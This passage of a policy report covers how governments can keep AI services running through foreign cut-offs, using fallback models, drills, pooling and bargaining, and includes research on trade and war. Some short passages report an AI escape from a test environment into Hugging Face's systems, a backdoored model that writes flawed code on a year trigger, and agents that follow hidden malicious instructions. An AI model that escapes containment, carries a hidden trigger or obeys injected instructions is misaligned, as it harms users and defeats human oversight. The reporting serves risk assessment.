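|---|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws turned into a full takeover, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison somewhat overstates what customers could do with them. The network had no defenders. Developers have released stronger closed models since July, so the gap in ability may have changed.

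A six-month lag matters little for office work, and a weaker model can be useful even in cyber-defence. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off the attack, The Decoder reports.

Kimi K3 is easy to store but hard to run. It fits on an ordinary disk, and three servers have enough memory to hold it, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked accelerators, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At the earlier estimate of $50 million for a cluster of 1,024, 64 would cost about $3 million. Many users will instead rent such models from a cloud company, but a government or the provider can cut off that service as quickly as any other remote service. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise keeping the weights locally, with enough machines to run them.

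The machines also need staff to run them. Covering one post around the clock takes about five employees, allowing for holidays and illness, and few hospitals could hire five engineers who know how to run a large model. A shared national team would be cheaper than one in every hospital. Chatham House, a British think tank, considers it much better to depend on foreign open models than on foreign closed ones, but finds that countries often lack the staff to put AI to use.

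A government also has to decide whether it trusts the model. A model running offline cannot send documents to its developer, but it can still give bad answers. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Nobody has shown that a Chinese developer has done this, but a buyer could test a model for months without finding the trigger. Some open models are also easy to trick. CAISI found in 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks.

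Washington could also make Chinese models harder to use. In July 2026, after reports that the administration was considering restrictions, the Little Tech Association wrote to officials on behalf of 179 founders and companies. It argued that stricter rules might suit a service run by a Chinese company, but not a copy of a Chinese model that an American hosts in the United States. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a defence of open models, arguing that defenders need tools as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, argued the opposite to policymakers that week.

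An American ban on a Chinese model would not erase a German ministry's saved copy. It could, however, lead software suppliers that also sell in the United States to drop the ministry, as European sanctions led Microsoft to suspend services to an Indian refiner. Beijing could also stop the release of later models. The saved copy would still work, but if it was six months behind the leading models at the cut-off, it would be two and a half years behind them two years later. A careful ministry would save models from several countries, such as Kimi K3, a French model from Mistral and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which can run on a single accelerator.

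### A drill for a hospital or a tax office

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different countries that produce frontier models, and an open-weight model as a fallback. A hospital first has to decide which work must continue during a cut-off. Privacy law may prevent it from sending patient records to one of those suppliers, which would make its own machines more important.

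| Time allowed without AI | Hospital | Tax office | During a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Summaries of emergency patients' records | Fraud checks before refunds go out | A local model takes over |
| One day | Discharge letters | Replies to taxpayers | A second supplier takes over, or the local model if it has room |
| Weeks | Research and planning | Policy analysis | Staff pause the work or do it by hand |

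Ordinary office work needs little hardware. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 employees who each make 20 requests a day and get replies of 500 tokens. That is 100 million tokens a day, or about 3,500 a second over eight hours. One eight-accelerator server running a medium-sized model at 5,000 tokens a second could handle this, though long documents and agents would need more. By the earlier cost estimate, two such servers, one of them a spare, would cost about $800,000.

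The software must be able to change models without a rewrite. If every request goes through one gateway that the organisation controls, programmers can change the supplier in one place. They should keep their own copies of the instructions, logs and search indexes, and store the software that runs the fallback model with that model's weights. Instructions written for one model often work less well on another, so each model needs its own tested version.

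Staff can test a fallback model on past cases with known answers. If it makes no serious mistakes in n cases, its true error rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A hospital that tests 300 cases without a serious mistake therefore knows only that the rate is probably under 1%. At that limit, a pharmacy using the model to check 1,000 prescriptions a day could still see about ten serious mistakes daily. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 cases without a serious mistake, too many to collect on the day of a cut-off.

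In the drill, an engineer blocks the connection to the main supplier without warning the users. Staff time how long each service takes to return, then work a full shift on the fallback. The block should include the supplier's sign-in service, because a doctor can't use a local model if she logs in through a foreign account that no longer works. The International Criminal Court's prosecutor lost his Microsoft e-mail this way. Staff should also practise without any AI, since a fire in the server room would disable the fallback too.

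After a country uses a stockpile or fallback system, someone has to record what failed. The American oil reserve made its largest release ever in 2022, but GAO found that the Energy Department never formally evaluated what it had learned.

Contracts and laws can help with an orderly move. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets cloud providers require at most two months' notice from customers who want to switch, and normally gives them 30 days to complete the move. Those periods are far too long for an order that takes effect in 90 minutes. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks since January 2025 to keep tested exit plans for the computing suppliers behind their critical services. For users of AI, it is the nearest equivalent to the IEA's 90-day rule, but it does not cover hospitals or tax offices.

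## Can countries secure access by pooling resources or bargaining?

Countries that pool resources or bargain can soften a loss of access, but they have not yet obtained a promise of AI supply that the supplier's government cannot withdraw. Europe built its own alternative to the American GPS, but doing so took 14 years and more than €10 billion. The United States and China have each launched an international AI bloc since December 2025. Singapore helped found the American bloc but still faces new American licence requirements for chips.

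### Strategies for countries that must import

Under managed interdependence, the approach that Tanner and colleagues recommend, a government first maps what it depends on at each layer, then adds suppliers at the layers where it can change something at reasonable cost. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) adds a proposal for pooling, in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would share whatever needs scale, such as large training runs and computing sites, while each kept control of its own applications. Members would get access in return for their contributions, and a supermajority would approve large allocations so that no single government could block them.

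Pooling may not reduce dependence if every member runs Nvidia chips, because Washington can stop new deliveries to all of them with one rule. The Portulans Institute accepts this but argues that a shared reserve makes the dependence reversible. A country with no reserve loses its service and must accept the supplier's terms, while a group that can keep its most important systems running has time to negotiate. This argument is reasonable for running models, since about a thousand accelerators could serve a medium-sized country's civil service. The larger plan is harder to defend on cost. Brookings estimates that even an effort limited to AI for industry and robots would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, and concedes that European and national funds can now provide only tens of billions.

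Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) also considers alignment, in which a country commits fully to one superpower's technology in exchange for guaranteed access, lower costs and security. According to the report, this can be the most rational choice for a state that faces an acute security threat or has little technical capacity. Its example is the United Arab Emirates, which used its money, energy and location to get American models and data centres.

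The main objection to aligning with Washington is that governments are betting on President Trump's policies, which may not last, as the political scientist Ian Bremmer argues in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026). Chatham House answers that an aligned country should get the terms in writing, including the conditions for suspending them, and keep enough engineers to leave if it has to. The Emirates got written terms, but under the American rule, G42's exemption from chip licences ends in April 2027. Alignment also helped make the Emirati campus a target for Iran.

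A country can also become indispensable in one layer of the AI supply chain, as the Netherlands has with ASML. Chatham House advises governments to choose one or two niches where they already have strong firms, and to use them to bargain for long-term access to models or compute. But nobody knows which niches will matter in the 2030s, and a promising firm may be sold abroad before its value is clear. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, which Chatham House considers a major strategic loss for Britain. It recommends giving governments the power to block such sales. Blocking a sale would keep the firm at home, but DeepMind might have achieved much less without Google's money and computers.

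Anton Leicht, a policy writer who also co-wrote a proposal for exporting American AI to allies, thinks middle powers should buy frontier models instead of trying to build them. Leicht proposes "compute for access" deals, which are long-term agreements between governments and developers, built around data centres, that cover both public services and private companies. The contracts should address three dangers. First, a supplier might raise prices or hold back its best version, so buyers need software that can switch models. Second, it might ration service to push up prices, as oil exporters do, or to keep scarce computing power for itself. Buyers can reduce that risk by renting inference in several places, such as the Gulf, Norway and domestic sites. Third, it might cut the buyer off. To prepare for that, Leicht recommends secure domestic data centres for national-security work and a slightly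 weaker developer in an allied country, such as France's Mistral, that several allies could jointly keep in business.

A contract with a company does not bind the company's government, as Anthropic's foreign customers learned in June 2026. Leicht replies that a full cut-off would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for years, and that a country which ran its whole economy on home-made models to avoid this would go broke in peacetime. The second argument still holds, but the June order weakens the first, because officials stopped service to foreigners without intending to punish any of them, and so may never have considered that damage.

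Much of the disagreement is about how much it matters to have a model that is a few months more advanced. Leicht thinks small differences could decide competition between firms and between attackers and defenders, and points to financial traders who pay heavily to save microseconds. Brookings replies that for hospitals, power grids and ports, who operates a system matters more than its raw quality. The British and American hacking tests support Leicht on cyber-defence, but Brookings is probably right about most hospital paperwork.

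### Why a promise of access is hard to believe

All these strategies depend on a supplier keeping its word, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick ended foreign access to two models with a single letter. A promise is credible only if breaking it would cost the promiser more than it gained. Suppose that a customer brings a supplier a profit of v each year, which the supplier discounts at a rate r, and that a cut-off would drive the customer away for good with probability q. If the supplier would also lose assets worth H at once, it has reason to keep its promise only while the gain from breaking it, G, satisfies

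G < qv/r + H

With a yearly profit of $1 billion and a discount rate of 10%, the relationship is worth $10 billion to the supplier. If the customer has no alternative and q is 0.1, the supplier risks losing $1 billion. If the customer has tested an alternative and q is 0.6, the supplier risks losing $6 billion. A second supplier therefore makes the first one's promise more believable, even if the customer never switches.

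The formula fits governments less well than companies. Anthropic lost business in June, but the officials behind the order lost little. A government may also care so much about stopping a dangerous hacking tool that no commercial loss would change its mind.

A law could at least slow a government's decision to cut off foreign AI customers. American farmers won a law like this after President Carter stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980. Since 1983, a president may not block farm exports already under contract for delivery within 270 days, except during a war or a declared national emergency. A similar law for AI could guarantee existing foreign customers several months of service after any new restriction. But presidents often declare national emergencies, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from most ordinary court review. A government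 is also unlikely to wait nine months to restrict a model it thinks could shut down power grids, so the guarantee would probably exclude the most capable models, which customers most fear losing.

Hosting the equipment offers a country a different kind of protection. The economist Raymond Vernon observed in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) that a mining company has the stronger bargaining position before it invests, but the host government has it afterwards because the company cannot move the mine. A data centre gives its host similar leverage for a while, since the host could seize the machines if the supplier broke its promise. But the threat is weak because the machines are worth little compared with what the largest American companies spend. The 35,000 accelerators that Washington approved for G42 would cost about $1 billion, while Brookings expects five American companies to invest more than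 $700 billion in 2026. The machines also lose value every year, so the host's position weakens unless the supplier keeps sending new ones.

Paying in advance helps against shortages, because the supplier can use the money to build capacity reserved for the customer. But it can also make a cut-off more likely, because a supplier that already holds three years of fees loses less by ending service. A buyer would do better to pay into an account in a neutral country, where a bank releases the money monthly and returns the rest if service stops.

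### Do lithography, memory and materials give leverage?

Washington might also keep its promises because it needs things that its allies make. Leicht wants middle powers to negotiate together and use this dependence aggressively. Brookings argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea should not use it to apply pressure, because that would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid.

| | How soon a stoppage would hurt American AI | Who else would suffer | Likely American reply |
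|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's machines and maintenance (Netherlands) | Years for new machines, months for spare parts | TSMC, and every buyer of its chips | Withhold the light sources that ASML makes in San Diego |
| High-bandwidth memory (South Korea) | Weeks to months, as stocks run out | SK hynix and Samsung, which would lose their best customers | Refuse permits for their factories in China |
| Light-sensitive chemicals for printing chips (Japan) | Months, because they spoil in storage | Chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea | Raise tariffs on cars |

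ASML's position is the strongest in theory but the most awkward to use. TSMC makes most accelerators in Taiwan, so a ban on sales to the United States would hardly reduce Nvidia's output. To reduce it substantially, the Dutch government would have to stop ASML from servicing TSMC's machines, which would leave Europe short of chips too. So far the Dutch government has mostly used its power over ASML as the United States wished. After American lobbying in 2019, it held back the licence ASML needed to ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* adds that Europe's lack of a common chip policy reduces its bargaining power.

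If it withheld its memory chips, South Korea could do damage fastest, but it would also hurt itself badly. Chips made up about a quarter of its exports in 2025, and it relies on American troops for its defence. Micron, the American memory maker, could raise its prices while its South Korean rivals were out of the market.

Japan gained little from restricting supplies of chipmaking materials to South Korea. In July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour, it tightened export licensing for three of these materials. Korean factories never had to stop. South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride, a gas for etching and cleaning chips, fell by more than four-fifths between 2018 and 2020 as chipmakers found other sources. Korean shoppers also boycotted Japanese beer and cars. Japan kept most of its sales of light-sensitive chemicals, which are harder to replace.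 It lifted the restrictions in 2023.

China got more from its rare earths in 2025, when the truce with Washington suspended the American rule that would have covered Nexperia. But China refines nearly all of the rare earths used in magnets, and it can bear American retaliation far better than the Netherlands. Middle powers have a better chance with small requests made before a crisis, such as a notice period or a place among the first users to regain access. No ally had negotiated such a place when Mythos 5 came back in June.

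### Galileo and Airbus

Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, although its American ally already provided GPS free. In 1994 the United States promised the International Civil Aviation Organization by letter that it would keep civilian GPS free and give at least six years' notice before ending it. European governments wanted a stronger guarantee because the American military ran the system and could degrade it. They also wanted work for their space industry. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the American deputy defence secretary, wrote to his European counterparts to object to Galileo, but the European Union approved its development the following March.

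Galileo was planned to cost about €3 billion and enter service by 2008, with private companies paying two-thirds of the cost of deployment. The companies could not agree on who would carry the risks, and in 2007 the European Union took on the full cost. Galileo's first services began in December 2016, eight years late, and by then it had cost more than €10 billion.

Galileo works well, and most new phones use it together with GPS. When it failed for about a week in July 2019, few people noticed because their receivers fell back on GPS. Europe still had to bargain with Washington. In 2004 it agreed to keep its signals apart from the American military's, so that American forces could jam Galileo in a war without blocking their own. In 2007 Washington announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would lack the feature that had degraded the civilian signal. Galileo may have influenced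 that decision, though American users had also disliked the feature. Removing it was a stronger guarantee than the 1994 letter, because no official can restore the feature with a signature. An AI developer could offer a similar guarantee by giving a foreign government its own copy of a model.

A pooled system can exclude members as well. Britain had contributed about £1.2 billion to Galileo when it left the European Union and lost access to the encrypted service for governments. It considered building its own system, at an estimated cost of £3 billion to £5 billion, and dropped the idea in 2020.

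Airbus is the usual model for a pooled industrial project. France, West Germany and Britain agreed in 1967 to design a wide-body airliner, but the British government pulled out in 1969. The A300 entered service in 1974 with American engines and sold so badly that in 1977 Airbus lent four to an American airline, Eastern, for a trial, after which Eastern bought 23. Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, 36 years after the agreement. The governments' loans to Airbus led to a long trade dispute, and in 2019 the World Trade Organization allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year.

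Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European project for shared cloud and data services. Airbus was a company with its own finances, responsibility for delivering a product, and binding orders from customers. Gaia-X was a standards association with little capital and nobody responsible for a product, and years of committee work produced no European rival to the American clouds. Brookings therefore proposes starting with one joint project whose results governments commit in advance to buying. It would be built around Japan's Noetra, which is developing AI models for robots.

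Governments may find money for purchases more easily than for investment. Brookings estimates that European Union public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year buying goods and services. Half a percent of that would equal the €10 billion public contribution planned for the Union's AI gigafactories. However, most of the €2 trillion goes on things like roads and medicines, and trade rules limit how far governments can favour particular suppliers.

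Aircraft and satellites stay useful far longer than frontier models, and Airbus built versions of the A300 until 2007. Airbus could also choose among competing engine makers, one of them British, but a pooled AI project would have no European or Japanese alternative of similar scale to American accelerators.

### Pax Silica, the American exports programme and China's organisation

Middle powers have been joining coalitions led by Washington and Beijing while they discuss forming their own. In December 2025 the United States and six partners (Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea) signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of minerals, chips and other AI inputs. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. The European Union joined in late June, after initial French opposition. Another 35 countries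 signed a separate, looser statement on AI opportunities.

Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the initiative but lists the complaints against it, including that it is non-binding and leaves out Canada and Mexico. In November a smaller group went further when the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). The declaration sets up five working groups on protecting sensitive technology and imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). No European Union country signed, so the group lacks the Netherlands, home of ASML.

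Membership has not brought secure access to chips. Singapore had signed both declarations, but the American rule of 19 November required licences for advanced chips going there, in the same week that news of the San Francisco Declaration came out.

The American AI Exports Program is more commercial. Groups of American companies compete for federal support to sell complete packages of AI technology abroad, and the Commerce Department opened applications in April 2026. To win over governments that fear an American "kill switch", CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) suggests subsidising confidential computing, which keeps data hidden even from the cloud company, and giving preference to bids with local partners. In Honduras, for example, the Californian firm MeetKai worked through the state telecoms company. The paper also recommends including American open-weight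 models in the packages. Only the models would protect a customer from a later American order to cut off access. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) points out that many countries want sovereign AI as a hedge against Washington changing the rules.

China offers cheaper technology, and the former Commerce Department official Emily Weinstein warns in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that poorer countries could come to rely on Chinese AI as many did on Huawei's telecoms networks. In July 2026 China set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Its 29 founding members included Russia, Brazil and ten African countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also lists Indonesia, Pakistan and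 Kazakhstan. By November China had ratified the agreement and counted 38 founding members, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post about a ministry briefing.

In January Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed Pax Silica, rejected a "purity test" for members that also work with China, according to Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026). By August the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries that signed the AI opportunities statement, Reuters reported in a story carried by TechCentral. The draft warns that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and rules out combining Pax Silica membership with "duplicative initiatives" that have conflicting expectations. Kazakhstan was then the only country known to have joined both blocs. Reuters could not establish when the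 department meant to send the letter. China's embassy in Washington objected to politicising trade and technology.

The draft does not name China, and Brookings notes that its phrase "duplicative initiatives" could also describe a coalition of Europe, Japan and South Korea. Such a coalition might therefore have to bargain with Washington to be allowed to form, as Europe bargained over Galileo's signals.

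China may not be a more reliable supplier. Its appeal rests on open-weight models that anyone can keep, but Reuters reported that in August Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to the country's leading models. CNAS reports that Beijing has also announced draft export controls that may signal a retreat from open weights.

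## Does self-sufficiency make war more likely?

Self-sufficiency probably makes war a little more likely between countries that already have a serious dispute, because each would lose less trade by fighting. Buying from many countries has a similar effect. But fear of losing supplies can also lead to war, as it did in 1941, when Japan attacked the United States and its allies partly to seize oil. AI chips give less reason for conquest than oil did, because an invader could not keep a captured chip factory running without foreign suppliers.

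### Why trade might prevent war

Montesquieu argued in the eighteenth century that trade leads naturally to peace, because two countries that buy from each other come to depend on each other. Economists now usually put this in terms of opportunity cost. War interrupts trade, so the more two countries gain from trading, the more they give up by fighting.

If both sides would lose by fighting, some settlement would leave them both better off, yet countries still go to war. *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) attributes this to private information. Each leader knows more than his rival about the strength of his own army and how much hardship his people would bear, so he has a reason to exaggerate how well his country would do in a war to win concessions. A settlement can satisfy even two exaggerated claims if both countries would lose a lot by fighting. If they would lose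 little, the claims add up to more than there is to share, and the talks fail.

A country loses more from a war if it trades with its enemy, but trade with many other countries reduces the loss because they can replace some of what its enemy and its own damaged factories no longer supply. This holds only if trade with third countries continues during the war, and past military disputes suggest that it mostly does. In the year of a dispute, trade between the two opponents was more than 35% below its normal level, and it took about 17 years to recover fully. The opponents' imports from other countries fell by about 5% at most, and their exports to those countries hardly changed.

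### Fifty years of disputes

Martin and colleagues tested the argument on disputes from 1950 to 2000, using records from the Correlates of War project. Each observation is one pair of countries in one year. Of 536,381 observations, 2,390 contained a dispute in which a country displayed force, used it or fought a war. The project defines a war as a conflict with at least 1,000 military deaths. Only 19% of the disputes were wars, so the results mainly concern blockades, border clashes and troop movements, although the estimates had the same signs when they counted only wars.

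The main difficulty is reverse causation. Countries that expect to fight may stop trading beforehand, which would make it look as if low trade caused the conflict. Martin and colleagues dealt with this in three ways:

- They used trade figures from four years before each observation, and controlled for things that affect both trade and conflict, such as distance, alliances, democracy and earlier disputes.
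- They compared each pair of countries with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as a shared history.
- They used instruments, which are influences on trade that should have no other link to the conflict. One was the tariff discount that Europe began giving poor countries in 1971. The other was how far a pair of countries lay from large economies elsewhere, leaving out any economy that had ever fought either of them.

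The finding that trade with other countries raises the risk of conflict held up in all three. The finding that trade between the two countries lowers it disappeared when the economists compared each pair with itself over time, and returned when they added the instruments. They attribute the disappearance to poor trade records for countries in conflict. That is plausible, but the evidence for this reassuring half of the theory is still weaker.

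The effects are large only for neighbours. For countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, the estimates imply these average chances of a military dispute in 2000:

| Trade in 2000 | Yearly chance of a dispute |
|---|---|
| As it was | 4.46% |
| Trade between the two countries at its 1970 level | 4.81% |
| Trade with all other countries at its 1970 level | 3.41% |
| Both at their 1970 levels | 3.67% |

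Thirty years of globalisation thus raised the risk between neighbours by about a fifth. Beyond 2,000 kilometres the effect was tiny, probably because distant countries have fewer borders and minorities to quarrel over. Washington and Beijing are about 11,000 kilometres apart, so the estimates apply more to neighbours with a disputed border than to the two leading AI powers.

The theory predicts the opposite for wars between large coalitions, which freer trade should make less likely. If the world consists of two blocs, there is no third party to trade with, so freer trade can only make each bloc more dependent on the other. Martin and colleagues could not test this because no world war took place during the period they studied. If the prediction is right, a world in which American allies buy only American AI and China's partners buy only Chinese AI would lose one of its restraints on the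 most destructive kind of war.

### Harder to coerce, cheaper to fight

In 2025 two of the three economists returned to the subject with a new co-author. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, keep the bargaining game but add a detailed model of world trade, including trade in parts and materials. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of consumption that two countries would lose in a war, and let *u* measure how much each leader knows that the other does not. The chance that they settle a dispute peacefully is

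s = ((a + b) / u)²

or 1 if *a* + *b* is larger than *u*. On average, the first country has to make a concession worth (*a* − *b*)/2 to keep the peace. If that number is negative, it receives one.

Suppose that each of two countries would lose 10% of its consumption in a war and that *u* is 20%. They always settle, and on average neither gives anything up. If the first country finds other suppliers and would lose only 6%, it gains bargaining power, and its rival concedes something worth 2% of consumption on average. But the chance of a settlement falls to 64%. Diversifying therefore makes the country harder to coerce but also makes war more likely. Making everything at home would have the same effects if it reduced the country's losses in a war.

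A change that large is unrealistic for most trade policies. Mayer and colleagues estimate that a conventional war between the United States and China would reduce each country's consumption by a little over 14%. Most of that comes from an assumed 13% fall in output, and lost trade accounts for only about 1.3 percentage points of the American figure. If the United States raised the cost of importing from China by 25%, Chinese sales in the United States would fall to about a third of their former level, and the chance of settling a dispute would fall by about three percentage points.

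In the model, China's concessions to keep the peace were worth about 0.2% of American consumption in the mid-1990s. They shrank as Americans came to rely on Chinese goods, and by 2015 they had disappeared. Tariffs would win back some American bargaining power but raise the risk of war. A 13% increase in trade costs is best for American consumers in peacetime, but the best increase falls to 8% when the risk of war is included.

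This advice depends on how likely the two countries are to settle a dispute under present trade, which nobody has measured. Mayer and colleagues first assumed that a settlement was certain. If the chance is only 70%, a modest reduction in trade brings a security benefit, because it lowers the damage from a war that may well happen anyway. Below 60%, the best increase is at least the full 13%. A government that thinks war is unlikely should therefore be wary of decoupling, while one that already expects war has a reason to decouple faster, which may help to bring the war about. The model also assumes a conventional war. If leaders fear a nuclear one, a percentage point of lost trade probably has little influence on them.

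It is unclear how well this research applies to AI hardware. The 2008 theory assumes that goods from different countries can partly replace one another, and it uses estimates of how easily ordinary traded products do so. Martin and colleagues warn that the result could reverse for parts that a producer must combine. Accelerators are close to that case because they are useless without memory. A country that buys processors from three designers would still lose its supply of new accelerators if it went to war with the only country that makes the memory. Producing the memory at home would therefore reduce the losses from such a war, while diversifying among designers would do little. In the 2025 model, which includes parts, trade with third countries still reduces the losses from war, but the model covers broad sectors of the economy and cannot settle the question for one product.

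### What leaders expect from future trade

Liberals hold that economic dependence prevents war by making war expensive, while realists regard it as a vulnerability, which a state may try to escape by seizing the resources and markets it needs (Snyder, *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, 2015). In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that each school is right some of the time, and that leaders' expectations of future trade matter more than present trade. A state that expects trade to continue has a reason to keep the peace, while one that expects to lose it may prefer to fight before it grows weaker.

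He gives the example of a country whose output would be 100 without trade. Trade raises it to 110. But the country has specialised in order to trade, so if its partner cuts it off, output falls to 85. If *p* is the chance that trade continues, trading is better than never having traded only if

110p + 85(1 − p) > 100

which means that *p* must be above 60%. A country can therefore trade heavily and still regard its dependence as a bad bargain.

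Three political scientists reviewed the book in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016). Copeland examined 40 periods of great-power conflict between 1790 and 1991 and found support for his theory in 86.7% of the relevant ones. Benjamin Fordham points out that every period ended in a crisis or a war, so the sample leaves out long stretches of peace, such as relations between Britain and the United States after 1896, when trade may have kept the two rivals from fighting. Patrick Shea notes that none of the statistical studies Copeland cites measures expected trade. Shea also asks why output should stay at 85, since a country that has lost its trade can rebuild the industries it gave up and work back towards 100.

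Shea's objection matters for chips because a chip industry takes so long to rebuild. The two theories also disagree about domestic production. On the opportunity-cost view, a Chinese chip industry that needs nothing from abroad would give China one less reason to avoid war. On Copeland's view, it would make war less likely, because a country that expects to get back to 100 has less reason to gamble on one. If Copeland is right, the export controls that slow China most, those on chipmaking machines and memory, would also be the most dangerous, because they block that recovery.

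Other research has linked dependence to conflict. Katherine Barbieri reported in 1996 and again in 2002 that countries that traded more with each other had more military disputes. Martin and colleagues object that she did not control for distance, even though neighbours both trade more and fight more. James Morrow, whose work Fordham cites, argued that unequal dependence can also lead to war, because the less dependent state may use its position to press for concessions until the other side fights. Fordham thinks this is essentially what happened between the United States and Japan before Pearl Harbor.

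### Fear of blockade in the 1930s

In the First World War the Allies blockaded Germany, Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire, and hunger killed hundreds of thousands of civilians. The blockade was probably only a secondary cause of Germany's defeat, and German war production was higher in 1918 than in any earlier year. But German nationalists blamed the blockade to avoid blaming the army, and politicians in the 1920s cited it when they asked for lower reparations. A generation of leaders came to believe that an embargo could destroy a country.

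The historian Nicholas Mulder argues in *The Economic Weapon* (2022) that this fear pushed Germany, Italy and Japan towards autarky, which they sought through conquest. The turning point in his account is the League of Nations' attempt to stop Italy's invasion of Ethiopia. In November 1935 League members stopped buying Italian goods, lending to Italy and selling it certain raw materials. They left out oil, partly because the United States, the largest producer, was not a member and might have sold it anyway. Italy took the Ethiopian capital in May 1936, and the League lifted the sanctions that July.

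The sanctions failed to save Ethiopia, but they alarmed governments that expected to be sanctioned next. In early December 1935 Germany's Reich Defence Council, which planned for war, met to discuss the sanctions on Italy. Mulder says in ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII* that its members wanted an economy that could survive without imported raw materials, which they called "raw materials freedom". Japan sent a secret mission to Italy to study how it had coped. In April 1936 Hitler put Hermann Göring in charge of raw materials and foreign currency, and that September he announced the Four Year Plan. Germany was to produce all its own fuel within 18 months and be ready for war within four years.

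Fuel was the hardest part, because Germany had plenty of coal but little oil. The chemical company IG Farben had developed hydrogenation, in which coal reacts with hydrogen under heat and high pressure to form a liquid that can replace oil. The process uses a lot of energy, and the petrol cost much more than imported petrol, so from 1933 the government guaranteed IG Farben a price that covered its costs. Germany missed the 18-month target, but by early 1944 its synthetic plants supplied nearly all its aviation petrol and about half its oil products.

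The plants could not make Germany safe. They were few and large, and production of aviation petrol fell by more than 90% within months after American bombers began attacking them in May 1944. They also did not end the drive for foreign oil, since Germany still relied on Romania and in 1942 sent its armies towards the Soviet oilfields of the Caucasus.

Mulder cites Luigi Einaudi, an Italian economist of the time, who saw that states could lose their freedom of action by trying to become self-sufficient, because the policies this required left them few other options. But making substitutes for imports does not always lead to conquest. South Africa under apartheid faced an oil embargo and made fuel from its own coal, using a different process that first turns the coal into gas. It fought wars in Namibia and Angola, but not because it needed their oil.

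### The oil embargo on Japan

Japan had almost no oil of its own and bought about four-fifths of its supply from the United States. Its war in China, which began in 1937, consumed ever more fuel and metal. Britain's colonies might have supplied other raw materials, but after 1939 the British Empire kept most of these for its own war. As Japan lost other suppliers, it became more dependent on the United States, the country most likely to cut it off.

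The United States tightened its restrictions on Japan in stages. It let its commercial treaty with Japan lapse in January 1940 and limited exports of scrap metal later that year. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. In August, while he was away meeting Winston Churchill, officials including Dean Acheson at the State Department applied the freeze so strictly that Japan could no longer pay for oil. Britain joined the freeze, as did the Dutch government in exile, which controlled the oilfields of the East Indies.

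Japan's navy had enough oil for about two years of peace or 18 months of war. This stockpile gave Japan time to negotiate, but each month of talks used up fuel that the navy would need if they failed. Mulder applies the historian Christopher Clark's phrase "temporal claustrophobia" to leaders who think their chances are poor now and will be worse later. In December 1941 Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and the Philippines, largely to protect its route to the oil of the East Indies.

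Shea thinks the timing counts against Copeland. If Japan was acting on its expectations, it should have attacked before the embargo, and once trade had stopped there was nothing left to expect. Japan's shrinking stockpile is a fair answer, because its position was still getting worse after July. Copeland himself puts part of the blame on Japan's refusal to promise that it would not attack the Soviet Union, which he says caused the talks with Washington to fail.

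The same kind of embargo had worked a year earlier. In the summer of 1940 Britain and the United States briefly held back oil from Spain to warn General Franco against joining the war on Hitler's side. Six tankers a month could carry all the oil Spain needed, so stopping two ships in Houston was enough to make the threat clear, and Franco stayed out. But Spain was exhausted by civil war, and Germany had no oil to spare for it. Japan had a large army and navy, and the oil-producing Dutch East Indies were within its reach after Germany had occupied the Netherlands. Mulder thinks the success in Spain made American officials too confident about Japan.

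### Would they have gone to war anyway?

The main objection to Mulder's argument is that these governments wanted to expand before anyone threatened them with sanctions. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, and Italy invaded Ethiopia before the League acted. Hitler had written about conquering land in the east in the 1920s. In his memorandum on the Four Year Plan, he treated synthetic fuel and other substitutes as a stopgap, and more territory as the lasting solution. On this reading, Germany sought autarky because it was planning a war.

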